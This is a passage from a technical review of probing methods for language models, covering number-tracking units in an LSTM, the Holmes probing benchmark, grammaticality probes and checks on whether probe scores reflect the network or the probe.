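To find what opens and closes these gates at the right moments, the researchers did use a probe. They fitted a linear regression to predict each word's syntactic depth, the number of grammatical phrases still open at that point, and it explained 85% of the variation on new data. Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, the number units therefore tend to keep their contents and block input from new nouns.

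Lakretz and colleagues took this circuit as evidence that the network relies on sentence structure and that superficial rules, such as using the number of the first noun, cannot fully explain its success. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than the evidence for the number units, though. Removing all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun, but removing unit 1150 alone did not bring accuracy down to chance, as removing certain other units did.

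### What ablation added to the probes

The probes had shown that the second layer encodes number and roughly when it does so. But a probe fitted to all 650 units of a layer does not show which units the network's output depends on, or how the network keeps the information from one word to the next. Ablation identified those units, and plots of the gates showed how the network keeps the information.

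The study also explains why attractors caused probe errors. When Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear probe at the subject, using all units except the two number units, it gave the right number for several words and then switched to the attractor's number. They identified ten units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing these ten units significantly reduced accuracy on the easiest sentences, where removing either number unit had made little difference. Probes fitted to the number units alone remained accurate up to the verb. The network thus encodes two numbers at once, and a probe fitted to the whole state can mix them up.

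Hupkes, who worked on both studies, later checked what the number units do when the network chooses the wrong verb. On sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", the units behaved almost identically whether the network was right or wrong. The correct number was stored, but something else, possibly the units that track the most recent noun, seems to have outweighed it. On more varied sentences from Wikipedia, the number units behaved differently when the network was wrong, which fits the earlier finding that some errors begin at the subject. If errors have at least two causes, that might explain why altering the states at the subject corrected only some of them.

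Ablation can miss information that many units share, and testing every pair of units in this network would take more than 840,000 ablations. The results also depend on the test sentences. On the naturally occurring sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, made little difference. Researchers who had used only those sentences would probably have missed unit 988.

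A third study of the network, also described in Hupkes's dissertation, suggests a reason for this difference. Hupkes, Jumelet and Zuidema calculated how much each input word contributed to the probability of the verb. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, while singular verbs depended little on it because the network's constant terms already favoured them. Lakretz and colleagues suggested instead that the network defaults to plural verbs when it is unsure, because plural forms are more common in English. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so three close studies of one variable in one network still left some questions open.

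### Whether the findings hold in other networks

The ability to handle agreement is not limited to the published model. Accuracy varied little across the five best English LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points on the original sentences and 1.6 on the nonsense ones, and their LSTMs did well in all four languages. But they selected these models for their quality. Across all the English LSTMs they trained, those that predicted text less well also tended to do worse on agreement. These tests measure behaviour, so they do not show whether the networks use the same mechanism.

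There is much less evidence that the mechanism recurs across trained networks. In footnotes, Lakretz and colleagues state that their key findings also held for versions of the model trained from other random starting points and with other settings, and Hupkes states that other runs confirmed the main results. Neither gives figures, so it is unclear how many networks they checked or whether each had exactly one unit for singular and one for plural. Lakretz and colleagues left other languages and types of network to future work.

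To repeat the analysis, researchers also have to search each new network from scratch, because the numbers 776 and 988 only identify positions in one network's second layer. Training from another random start could give those positions entirely different roles.

### A second hypothesis, tested on five networks

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained five LSTMs with the same design and training text as the published model but different random starting points. They studied monotonicity, a property of meaning.

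Monotonicity determines whether a sentence stays true when a term in it is replaced by a more specific or more general one. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", so the position after "didn't eat" is downward monotone, where a more specific term can replace a general one. "Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies", so the position after "ate" is upward monotone, where a more general term can replace a specific one. Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that, to a good approximation, are acceptable only in downward monotone positions. We can say "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies". A model that predicts "any" well may therefore have learned something about monotonicity.

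The labels came from Warstadt and colleagues' large collection of sentences, which covers nine types of environment and pairs each downward monotone sentence with a minimally different upward monotone one. The researchers fitted linear probes to the hidden state just before the negative polarity item because monotonicity should affect the network's prediction of the item at that position.

A probe fitted to all nine environments was right 97% of the time. But it could have just learned a separate cue for each environment, such as "not" in one and "rarely" in another, so the researchers also fitted probes to eight environments and tested them on the ninth. They also trained new networks on text without sentences containing negative polarity items, in case the probe was only detecting that "any" or "ever" might come next. The table shows the average accuracy on each held-out environment, with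 the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Held-out environment | Trained on full text | Trained without negative polarity items |
|---|---|---|
| Negative determiners ("no teacher") | 97% ± 1 | 94% ± 1 |
| "Only" | 94% ± 3 | 95% ± 2 |
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 93% ± 2 | 88% ± 2 |
| Embedded questions ("wonder whether") | 93% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 |
| Sentence negation ("was not") | 91% ± 2 | 86% ± 4 |
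| Conditionals ("if") | 81% ± 16 | 89% ± 11 |
| Simple questions ("did the boy") | 80% ± 8 | 78% ± 5 |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 78% ± 5 | 77% ± 3 |
| Superlatives ("the oldest") | 66% ± 4 | 57% ± 3 |

The scores suggest that the networks encode monotonicity in a similar way across most of the environments, though hardly at all for superlatives. Removing negative polarity items from the training text made surprisingly little difference, and the probe for all nine environments still scored 95%. Jumelet and colleagues also found that the information the probes used overlapped significantly with the information the networks used to predict negative polarity items.

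The result for conditionals shows why it matters to train more than one network. The standard deviation is 16 points, so one training run could easily produce a probe that generalises almost perfectly to conditionals, while another produces one that does little better than guessing. Researchers who trained only one network could have reported either result in good faith. For negative determiners, though, one network would have been enough.

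### The cost of each new pair

Hupkes notes that all three studies of English in her dissertation consider "one particular pre-trained LSTM network". Nearly all the work concerned a single hypothesis about that network. The studies explain which units store grammatical number, how their gates protect it and what happens when the network makes errors, which a probe's score cannot show.

Parts of this work are easy to automate. A program can fit the probes, alter the states and remove 1,300 units one after another. But people still had to write the sentence templates, notice that unit 1150 follows the span from subject to verb, and trace its connections to the number units. Researchers can reuse the templates for a second English network, but they have to find and interpret the units again. A second hypothesis also needs new sentences. Studying a hundred hypotheses in fifty models this closely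 would mean five thousand separate investigations, each requiring human judgement.

Jumelet and colleagues compromised by studying several networks in less detail, which took less work than studying each one closely. Each network took about 40 hours to train on one graphics processor, and they could apply the same probes to all of them without further labelling. They learned how much the result varied between training runs, but not which units encode monotonicity or how the gates maintain it.

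Exhaustive ablation was also practical because the network was small. Jumelet (2024) recalls in his dissertation, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, that the language models his group used around 2018 were more than a thousand times smaller than models like ChatGPT. A larger network has more units to remove, and each test of the damaged network takes longer.

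## Surveys of many properties across many models

In a survey, researchers collect many sets of labels, fit a probe for each set to many models and compare the scores, without tracing how any of the models works inside. This is the easiest way to cover more properties and models, but for years hardly anyone did it on a large scale.

### How little researchers had covered

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed the probing literature before building the benchmark they present in *Holmes*. They started with about 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023, mostly at the main conferences on language processing. A program selected 493 that used "probing" or "probe" in the title or repeatedly in the text. The researchers then removed irrelevant papers by hand and added some that the program had missed, including early ones that used the term "diagnostic classifiers", for a total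 of 274 studies. About three quarters of these fitted classifiers to internal states, and most of the others had models fill in missing words.

The 274 studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, which makes 46,529 possible pairs. Most of the work went into a few of these pairs. Researchers had run 72% of the tasks on BERT and 42% on its successor RoBERTa, but more than 20% on only one other model. The most popular task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe classifies each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had run it on only 23% of the models, and no other task on more than 20%.

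If researchers tried every task except one on at most a fifth of the models, they tested at most about a fifth of the task-model pairs. The true share is probably much lower, because a typical study covered a few tasks and a few models. Studies of the probing method itself used an even narrower set of 24 models and 36 tasks.

A small share of the 274 studies cover recurrent networks. Only ten date from before 2019, when researchers mostly worked on LSTMs and fixed word vectors. After BERT appeared, researchers turned to transformers, and the number of studies per year rose, reaching 90 in 2022. The search ended in August 2023, so it missed any later work on newer recurrent models.

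Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, extended the count to July 2025 for research on syntax. They found the same concentration across 337 articles with 1,015 results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is studied in 91% of the articles and is the only language in 69%. Most articles (62%) study a single category of syntactic phenomena.

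Their review covers only transformers. They excluded studies that dealt mainly with recurrent networks and caution that their findings may not carry over to such networks. However, their database includes the excluded articles with the reason for each exclusion, so it would be a good place to start the same count for recurrent models.

Graichen and colleagues also found that the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 24 in 2022 to nine in 2023, a decline they connect with Belinkov's critical review. Almost no studies probe models that read only from left to right. They suspect this is an accident of timing, since these models became the main object of study just as probing declined. The recurrent language models built since 2023 also appeared during this decline.

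Graichen and colleagues wanted to combine the results in the whole database to establish what transformers know about syntax. They gave up because the studies defined and measured the same phenomena in too many different ways, and some didn't even give the full name of the model. They used BLiMP instead, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule of grammar, but only 11 of the 25 usable papers reported results for each category. A table compiled from separate papers may therefore have many entries that nobody can compare, which is a good argument for running the same tests on every model.

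### Early batteries with recurrent encoders

Sets of standard tests existed before Holmes, and the first ones included recurrent networks. In 2018, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues published ten tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. Holmes still uses eight of them. In one of these, the probe predicts the number of words in the sentence, and in another, the depth of its grammatical tree. In a third, it must detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?", and in a fourth, whether two clauses joined by "and" have been swapped.

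Conneau and colleagues applied the tasks to three encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector. Two were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions, and the third was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows. They trained each encoder for several purposes, such as translation. Encoders of different designs could do equally well at the purpose they were trained for and still produce vectors with different linguistic properties, so measuring that performance is a poor substitute for probing.

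In 2019, Liu, Gardner and colleagues compared versions of ELMo, which was originally built from LSTMs, with two transformers, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. Most of their tasks concerned single words or pairs of words. In the LSTMs, the first layer was the most useful across tasks, and higher layers were more specialised for predicting words. The transformers showed no such steady trend, and their middle layers tended to do best. So a survey that takes its vectors from one fixed layer can favour one design over another.

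### How the Holmes benchmark works

Holmes contains 208 English datasets drawn from 33 earlier works. Waldis and colleagues sort them into five types.

| Type | Datasets | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology (forms of words) | 19 | "the cucumber were hurled into the air" | wrong |
| Syntax (structure of sentences) | 75 | the word "cucumber" in that sentence | singular noun |
| Semantics (meaning) | 67 | the word "Paris" | city |
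| Reasoning (negation, comparison and similar) | 19 | "I don't like bananas" | negated |
| Discourse (links across a text) | 28 | two sentences | whether the second follows the first |

The 208 datasets are somewhat less varied than their number suggests. BLiMP supplies 67 of them and a similar collection called Zorro supplies 21, and in all 88 the probe's task is to decide whether a sentence is acceptable. The researchers themselves count 66 phenomena across the datasets. How the phenomena are sorted is also open to dispute. Holmes places negative polarity items under semantics, for example, while Graichen and colleagues count them as part of syntax in a broad sense.

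For each dataset, the researchers run the text through the frozen model and record the vectors from its last layer. They use a word's own vector if the task concerns that word, and the average of the word vectors if it concerns a phrase or sentence. For tasks about two phrases or sentences, they join the two vectors end to end. Unless a dataset has its own split, they train a linear probe for 20 rounds on 70% of the examples, use another 10% to choose the best round, and score the probe on the remaining 20%. They repeat this with five random seeds. Across 59 models, this makes 12,272 dataset-model pairs and 61,360 probes.

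The score for most tasks is the macro F1. For each label, let P be the share of the probe's uses of that label that are right, and R the share of the true cases that it finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the macro F1 is the average over all labels. A rare label counts as much as a common one, so a probe cannot score well just by always naming the most common. Where the target is a number, the score is the correlation between the probe's guesses and the true values.

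Waldis and colleagues rank the models by mean winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. A model that beats 29 of its 58 rivals on every dataset has a winning rate of 50%. The rate therefore depends on which models are included. Sixteen of the 59 are versions of Pythia, a family released for research, so a model's rank depends considerably on how it compares with Pythia.

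The scores are stable across the five repetitions, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. By comparison, rewording a prompt shifts a model's results by 0.07, according to a study that Waldis and colleagues cite. But the repetitions restart only the probe. Each model in the table comes from a single training run, and in Jumelet and colleagues' study of monotonicity, the results for conditionals changed considerably between runs.

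The researchers also used control tasks and a measure based on description length to check how much of a score comes from the probe itself. The average selectivity was a reassuring 0.31, but to save computation they measured it only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters. The check matters more for larger models, because they usually have longer vectors, which give a linear probe more weights and so more room to memorise random labels.

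### Size, architecture and instruction tuning

FLAN-UL2, a transformer with 20 billion parameters, ranked first overall, though no model came first on every task. The probes generally scored higher on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. This pattern suggests where to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that the models encode more about grammar than about meaning, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels.

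The most striking difference was between encoders and decoders. A word's vector reflects the context on both sides of the word in an encoder such as BERT, but only the context to its left in a decoder such as GPT-2 or Llama. Waldis and colleagues compared five encoders with six decoders, all with at most 220 million parameters. The encoders had a winning rate of 52% and the decoders 21%, with the largest gap in morphology and syntax. In part-of-speech tagging of twenty very common words, such as "the", even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave less consistent results than the 110-million-parameter BERT.

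Their explanation is that a decoder's vector for "the" depends heavily on the word's position, since at the start of a sentence the model has no earlier words to draw on. If that is right, recurrent language models that read from left to right have the same handicap, and a low rank for one of them would not be evidence against recurrence. The choice of layer may also contribute, because a decoder's last layer has to predict the next word, while BERT learns to fill in a missing word at that word's own position. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture.

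Their comparison of sizes is easier to interpret because it stays within families of similar models. Across the eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the winning rate rises from about 20% to 60%. Across the five sizes of T5, an encoder-decoder model, it rises from about 40% to 70%. Results on morphology and syntax improve abruptly once Pythia exceeds half a billion parameters and T5 exceeds one billion, then improve slowly. Results on the other three types improve more steadily.

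Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average over eleven comparisons, it raised the winning rate by 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, and lowered it by 3% for semantics. The effects varied widely, for example among the four tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Type | Tülu 2 | Orca 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
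| Morphology | +6% | 0% | +9% | +26% |
| Syntax | +3% | −4% | +6% | +9% |
| Semantics | −13% | −6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | +1% | +3% | +7% | +8% |
| Discourse | −13% | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Overall | −4% | −3% | +4% | +7% |

All four versions started from the same network, so the differences must come from the later training. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the quality of the instructions matters more than their number, since Vicuna learned from 125,000 and Tülu from about 330,000, but with only four models this is a guess. The table does show that a score applies to one version of a model. Surveys therefore have to record the version, which many of the articles reviewed by Graichen and colleagues did not do.

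Waldis and colleagues compared probing models with asking them about grammar in prompts. For 40 decoders and 22 of the BLiMP datasets, the rankings from the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Most of the answers to prompts were worse than chance, presumably because the prompts also tested whether a model could follow the instructions. Prompting is even less suitable for small recurrent models that were not trained to answer questions.

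### No recurrent model among the 59

None of the 59 models in Holmes is recurrent. Fifty-seven are transformers (six encoders, 37 decoders and 14 encoder-decoders), and the other two are sets of GloVe vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

The method could cover recurrent models, even though the list of tested models does not. Waldis and colleagues count anything that turns text into vectors as a language model, and they stress that their procedure works for every type. Someone with a recurrent model could run the benchmark on it without writing new labels. It would make sense to compare the result with decoders of similar size and training data, because a comparison with BERT would confound recurrence with reading direction.

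The last layer's output also leaves out part of what a recurrent model retains. This would have mattered little for the LSTM Giulianelli and colleagues studied, since their probes for grammatical number did about as well on the second layer's hidden state as on its memory cell. But newer recurrent models have a recurrent state much larger than the vector Holmes would record, and the benchmark has no procedure for reading that state.

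### FlashHolmes

The full benchmark is slow to run on large models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, processing the 70 million tokens of text takes about six days on a graphics processor, and the probes take two more. Waldis and colleagues therefore made a smaller version called FlashHolmes. They removed the 18 datasets that require a licence and tested how many training examples they could drop before the ranking changed.

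They measured the change by how many places a model could be expected to move, with 95% confidence. This was about 0.9 places with half of the training examples and about 2.6 with one in 512. They chose one in 32, which gives about 1.5 places and needs about 3% of the computation, so the eight days would be reduced to roughly six hours.

The shortcut is well worth using to fill a table with many columns, but the researchers tested it only on the ranking of models. A probe with so few examples may miss a property that the model does encode, especially if the dataset was small to begin with. A low FlashHolmes score on a single property is therefore weaker evidence than a low overall rank. The researchers also calibrated the shortcut on the models in their own list, and whether it preserves a recurrent model's rank is untested.

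Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used FlashHolmes in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, which tests whether compressed models still predict human brain activity, recorded in scans of nine people listening to stories. They compressed three families of transformers with 1 to 14 billion parameters in several ways, either by storing the weights with less precision or by deleting the smallest ones. They then ran FlashHolmes on the original and compressed models to find out which linguistic properties the compressed models encoded less well.

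Compression lowered the probes' scores for discourse, syntax and morphology, but most methods left the predictions of brain activity largely unchanged. This is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a general measure of a model's quality. The study also has practical relevance for surveys, because Oota and colleagues, who specialize in brain imaging and language models, were able to use existing labels to get the linguistic profile they needed of many model variants.

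### Grammaticality probes in 2026

Two studies from 2026 instead examine one property thoroughly. Both test whether language models encode grammaticality, meaning whether a sentence obeys the rules of the language. Grammaticality differs from probability, since a common mistake can be more probable than a correct but unusual sentence.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, produced the labels automatically. They took 50,000 sentences from existing texts and used a program to damage each one by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They labelled the originals grammatical and the damaged versions ungrammatical. A language model used to check 5,000 of the pairs classified about 94% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical.

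Researchers fitted linear probes to the vector at the end of each sentence in six transformers with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The main test used sentences that linguists had written or selected, with errors much subtler than a random shuffle. On three English collections, the probes separated good sentences from bad ones better than the models' own probabilities did. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical and one was merely implausible, the probes did worse than the probabilities. So the probes seem to detect grammar in particular rather than oddness in general.

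The probes also worked to some extent in languages they were not fitted on. The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each figure is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Language | Model's own probability | Probe fitted on English |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
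| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Gemma did best of the four models in this test, and the smaller ones gained less. In all four, the probabilities were still better for choosing between two nearly identical Dutch sentences. Probes fitted on other languages transferred less well than the English ones, possibly because English dominates the training text. Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers generally worked best, which adds to the doubts about relying on the last layer.

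Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 transformers from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They average the vectors of the grammatical sentences to get μ₁ and those of the ungrammatical ones to get μ₀, and take the difference

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

as the direction of grammaticality. After centring the vectors, they call a new sentence grammatical if θ · x is above zero. A probe like this has little opportunity to learn anything complicated by itself. They count it as successful on a dataset if it beats probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

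One study fitted a probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP. The probe succeeded on 13% of the datasets in the smallest Pythia model and 94% in the largest Qwen3 model, and model size was the best predictor of success. Any comparison between a recurrent model and a transformer would have to account for size, or it may only measure which of the two is larger.

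They then fitted separate probes to 40 of the BLiMP datasets and tested each one on all 40. They did this just before the error, at the error, and at the end of the sentence, which made 120,000 combinations across 25 models. The probes detected no errors before the error occurred, as they should. At the end of the sentence, a probe fitted to one phenomenon often worked for others too, and leaving out the tests within the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points on average. Many different kinds of error therefore seem to move the vector in a similar direction.

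The probes might have relied on probability, since ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable. To rule this out, Li and Kim fitted new probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Probes that relied on probability should have failed on these sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

These success rates can overstate how well the probes work, because a probe needs only a five-point margin to succeed. In the five strongest models, the successful English probes were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the Llama models, probes fitted on English did nearly as well on five other languages as probes fitted on those languages, but the English probes succeeded far less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

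Although the two studies used different labels, probes and layers, both found that grammaticality can be read linearly, in a way that generalises to kinds of error not used for fitting. Together they make the result more convincing for transformers than either study does alone. Neither tested a recurrent model, but Wang and colleagues' labels would be easy to reuse for one because they require only a collection of text and a short program.

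### Labels for sentences and hypotheses about steps

A survey like Holmes is useful for ranking models and finding the properties they encode poorly, but it is much less suited to explaining how a network arrives at its result, which is what diagnostic classifiers were invented to do. Testing for a strategy such as the cumulative one for arithmetic requires a target after every word, and most labels in a survey describe the finished sentence or phrase.

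For example, the sentence-length probe in Holmes has to recover the length from an average of the sentence's vectors. One model might get a perfect score because it keeps a running count, and another because its vectors contain traces of position that let the probe work out the length. Testing for the count at each step would show whether a model keeps one.

Surveys also rarely include rival hypotheses, which were needed to interpret the probes' scores on the arithmetic network. Probe scores don't show that a model uses what the probe finds, so Graichen and colleagues recommend combining probes with interventions. This takes more work for each pair of property and model.

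Some of these limits come from the choice of labels and could be overcome. Holmes needs only vectors and targets, and the target for each word can be a number or a category. Researchers could add a strategy and its rivals to a survey as separate rows if a program can compute what each one predicts at every step, as it can for counting words or tracking open brackets. For most properties of English, they would first have to work out what the rival strategies are.

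## What a probe's score shows and how it can be checked

A probe might score 87.8% on some property (the figure is from Belinkov) because the network encodes the property and the probe reads it out. The probe might also have learned enough from its thousands of labelled examples to work out the answer itself. In that case, the score would describe the probe and its training data better than it describes the network. Researchers have devised several checks to distinguish these cases, and others to test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

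### Untrained networks as a baseline

The easiest baseline is the score from always predicting the most common label, which Allchin built into his recovery formula. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman used a much stricter one. They fitted probes to the hidden states of LSTMs that still had their random starting weights, and the probes were highly accurate. These networks had learned nothing about language, so the accuracy could not have come from training them.

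An untrained LSTM's state still contains information about the input, though the random weights scramble it. At each step, the network combines the current word's embedding with the previous state, using matrices that never change. Different words push the state in different directions, and the same word pushes it in a similar direction each time, so a probe can learn to recognise the traces that words leave. If "the" is a determiner everywhere in the training data, the probe only has to connect the trace of "the" with that label. The state also contains fainter traces of earlier words, so the probe might even learn from its labels that the word after "the" is often a noun, although the network itself has learned no grammar.

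Researchers usually check a probe's score by fitting the same probe to a trained network and to an untrained copy and reporting the difference. A large difference shows that training made the property easier to read. A small difference is harder to interpret because the test may be so easy that both probes do well.

### Test items that a probe can memorise

In edge probing, the probe receives the vector for a word or phrase, or for a pair of them, and has to label it. To find out how easy the tests are, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets for ten such tasks in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. They counted the test items that a simple lookup could solve because the same words occur in the training data and always have the same label there. If "Google" is always an organisation in the training data, for example, a probe can label it correctly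 in the test without using any context.

They then removed these items and compared BERT with an untrained copy of it. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe before and after the removal. The "before" figures are calculated from the scores after removal and the percentage drops they report.

| Task and dataset | Solved by lookup | Untrained BERT, before → after | Trained BERT, before → after |
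|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 62% → 17% | 97% → 82% |
| Names of people, places etc. (OntoNotes) | 71% | 51% → 36% | 93% → 88% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases (CoNLL) | 90% | 67% → 50% | 93% → 81% |
| Type of grammatical link between two words (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 53% → 34% | 87% → 79% |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 66% → 63% | 69% → 64% |
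| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 23% → 22% | 56% → 55% |

For parts of speech, much of the untrained network's score came from memorised words. Removing these words widened the gap between the trained and untrained networks from about 34 points to 64. In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the memorisable items lowered the scores of probes on untrained networks more than those of probes on trained ones.

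This is good evidence that memorisation explains much of what Zhang and Bowman saw, although Ray Choudhury and Kalra tested only BERT and RoBERTa, not LSTMs. Memorisation doesn't explain all of the results, though. When the task was to decide whether two words are linked, a linear probe did almost as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, even after the removal. A probe with a hidden layer did better on both and showed a larger gap between them, scoring 87% on the trained network and 80% on the untrained one.

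The filtered tests are also unusual samples of language. For parts of speech, only about 4,000 of 212,000 test items remain, all of them words that are new or have had more than one label. A low score on these items may not mean that a network encodes parts of speech poorly in general. The lookup is still well worth running on any dataset before fitting a probe, since a program can do it from the labels alone. But Ray Choudhury and Kalra offer no automatic way to remove biases from a dataset.

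### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network and changed the labels. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "the" as a noun. No network can have learned these labels from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Belinkov writes their measure as the difference between two scores:

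selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

Suppose a linear probe is right 90% of the time on the real task and 60% on the control task. Its selectivity is the difference, 30 points. A larger probe might score 92% and 85%, giving a selectivity of only 7 points. Its higher accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network because the probe can memorise almost anything. Hewitt and Liang found in practice that linear probes had high selectivity and non-linear probes had low selectivity.

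The choice of measure can also affect comparisons between networks. Belinkov notes that several studies got similar rankings of networks from simple and complex probes, but that ranking them by selectivity can reverse the order.

Control tasks suit properties of single words, because the same words occur again and again. How to design them for whole sentences is less clear, because most sentences occur only once. Hypotheses about steps have a similar problem. The running total in an arithmetic expression depends on everything read so far, so giving each word a fixed random label would be a poor control. The states of an unrelated automaton run over the same words might be a better control, because they also depend on what came before, but this would need testing.

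### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) scored probes on their complexity as well as their accuracy. Their measure, based on the principle of minimum description length, is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. Sending 100,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 100,000 bits. If the sender fits a probe first, the receiver can use it to predict most of the labels, so the message only needs to describe the probe and resolve its remaining uncertainty. This message is shorter when the property is easier to read from the states.

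For simple probes and large datasets, Ray Choudhury and Kalra give the length as

L = Σ −log₂ P(zᵢ | hᵢ) + K, with K ≈ (p / 2) · log₂ n

where P(zᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of item i, p is the number of parameters in the probe and n is the number of labels. (They leave the base of the logarithm open, and base 2 gives the length in bits.) A linear probe on 650 units has 651 parameters, so for 100,000 labels K is about 5,400 bits. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels cost another 15,200 bits, for a total of 20,600. If it manages only 0.8, the total is 37,600.

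Voita and Titov developed the method on ELMo, a recurrent network whose LSTMs read text in both directions. According to Ray Choudhury and Kalra, accuracy did not clearly separate ELMo from an untrained encoder on four of their seven datasets, but the description was much shorter for ELMo even when the accuracies were very similar.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is inherently better for this comparison. In the formula above, K depends only on the probe and the number of labels, so it is the same for a trained and an untrained network, and any difference must come from how well the probe fits. They add that removing memorisable items also separates the two networks, without a new measure. Their argument about K is fair for linear probes with plenty of data, but the formula is not valid for more complex probes, and Voita and Titov used a different estimate designed for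 neural networks. Description length also has some support beyond the comparison with untrained networks. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract by this measure.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected to the question itself. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, written I(z; h), which is the amount by which knowing the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about the property z. The network computes h from the sentence x, so h cannot contain more information about z than x does:

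I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)

Now suppose that no two sentences lead to the same hidden state. Then it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from the state, so x cannot contain more information than h either:

I(z; x) ≤ I(z; h)

The two amounts must therefore be equal. A perfect probe would do equally well on any network, trained or untrained, that keeps its inputs distinct. Asking whether such a network contains the information is then pointless, because it always contains as much as the sentence itself. On this view, researchers who want to estimate the information should use the most powerful probe available, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

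Pimentel and colleagues proposed to measure how much information is lost when a function c simplifies the hidden state:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

For example, c might keep only the identity of the current word. If the full state provides 2.0 bits about the property and the word alone provides 1.7, the context adds 0.3 bits. They argued that this was a better criterion than control tasks, but Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

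The objection is right that a probe can't show how much information a network has "added" to a sentence. But most researchers want to know how easily a simple model can extract the property, because later parts of the network have limited power too. Restricting the probe is reasonable for that purpose. Belinkov concludes that probes support absolute claims about a representation's quality much less well than relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

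The assumption behind the objection must also fail for recurrent networks once texts are long enough. A state of fixed size and finite precision has a finite number of possible values, but the number of possible texts is unlimited, so some long texts must end in the same state. Still, a state of 650 32-bit numbers could in principle distinguish every text of 1,300 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Real networks probably forget much sooner, so it makes sense to ask what they still retain after a long text.

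### Probes that fail on new collections of text

A probe can pass these checks and still depend on peculiarities of the collection that supplied its labels. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) give an example in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They fitted probes to predict a writer's proficiency in the language of a text, on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). The probes used hidden states from seven transformers with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, computed on 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages.

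They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement and is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for chance. It penalises a miss by two levels four times as heavily as a miss by one. For comparison, they trained a separate model on just three surface features: text length, average sentence length and average word length. The table shows the average score over all probes, both when the test texts came from the same nine collections as the training texts and when the researchers held back a whole collection for testing.

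| Test texts | Probes | Surface features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| New collection | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The probes scored about 35% lower and lost most of their advantage over the surface features. Without the second test, the researchers could easily have concluded that the models encode proficiency in a general form.

The data contained many shortcuts that the probes could use. In the Italian collection, only two of the 806 texts were above level B1, so a probe that detected Italian could rule out the higher levels without assessing the writing. Essay topics also varied with the level.

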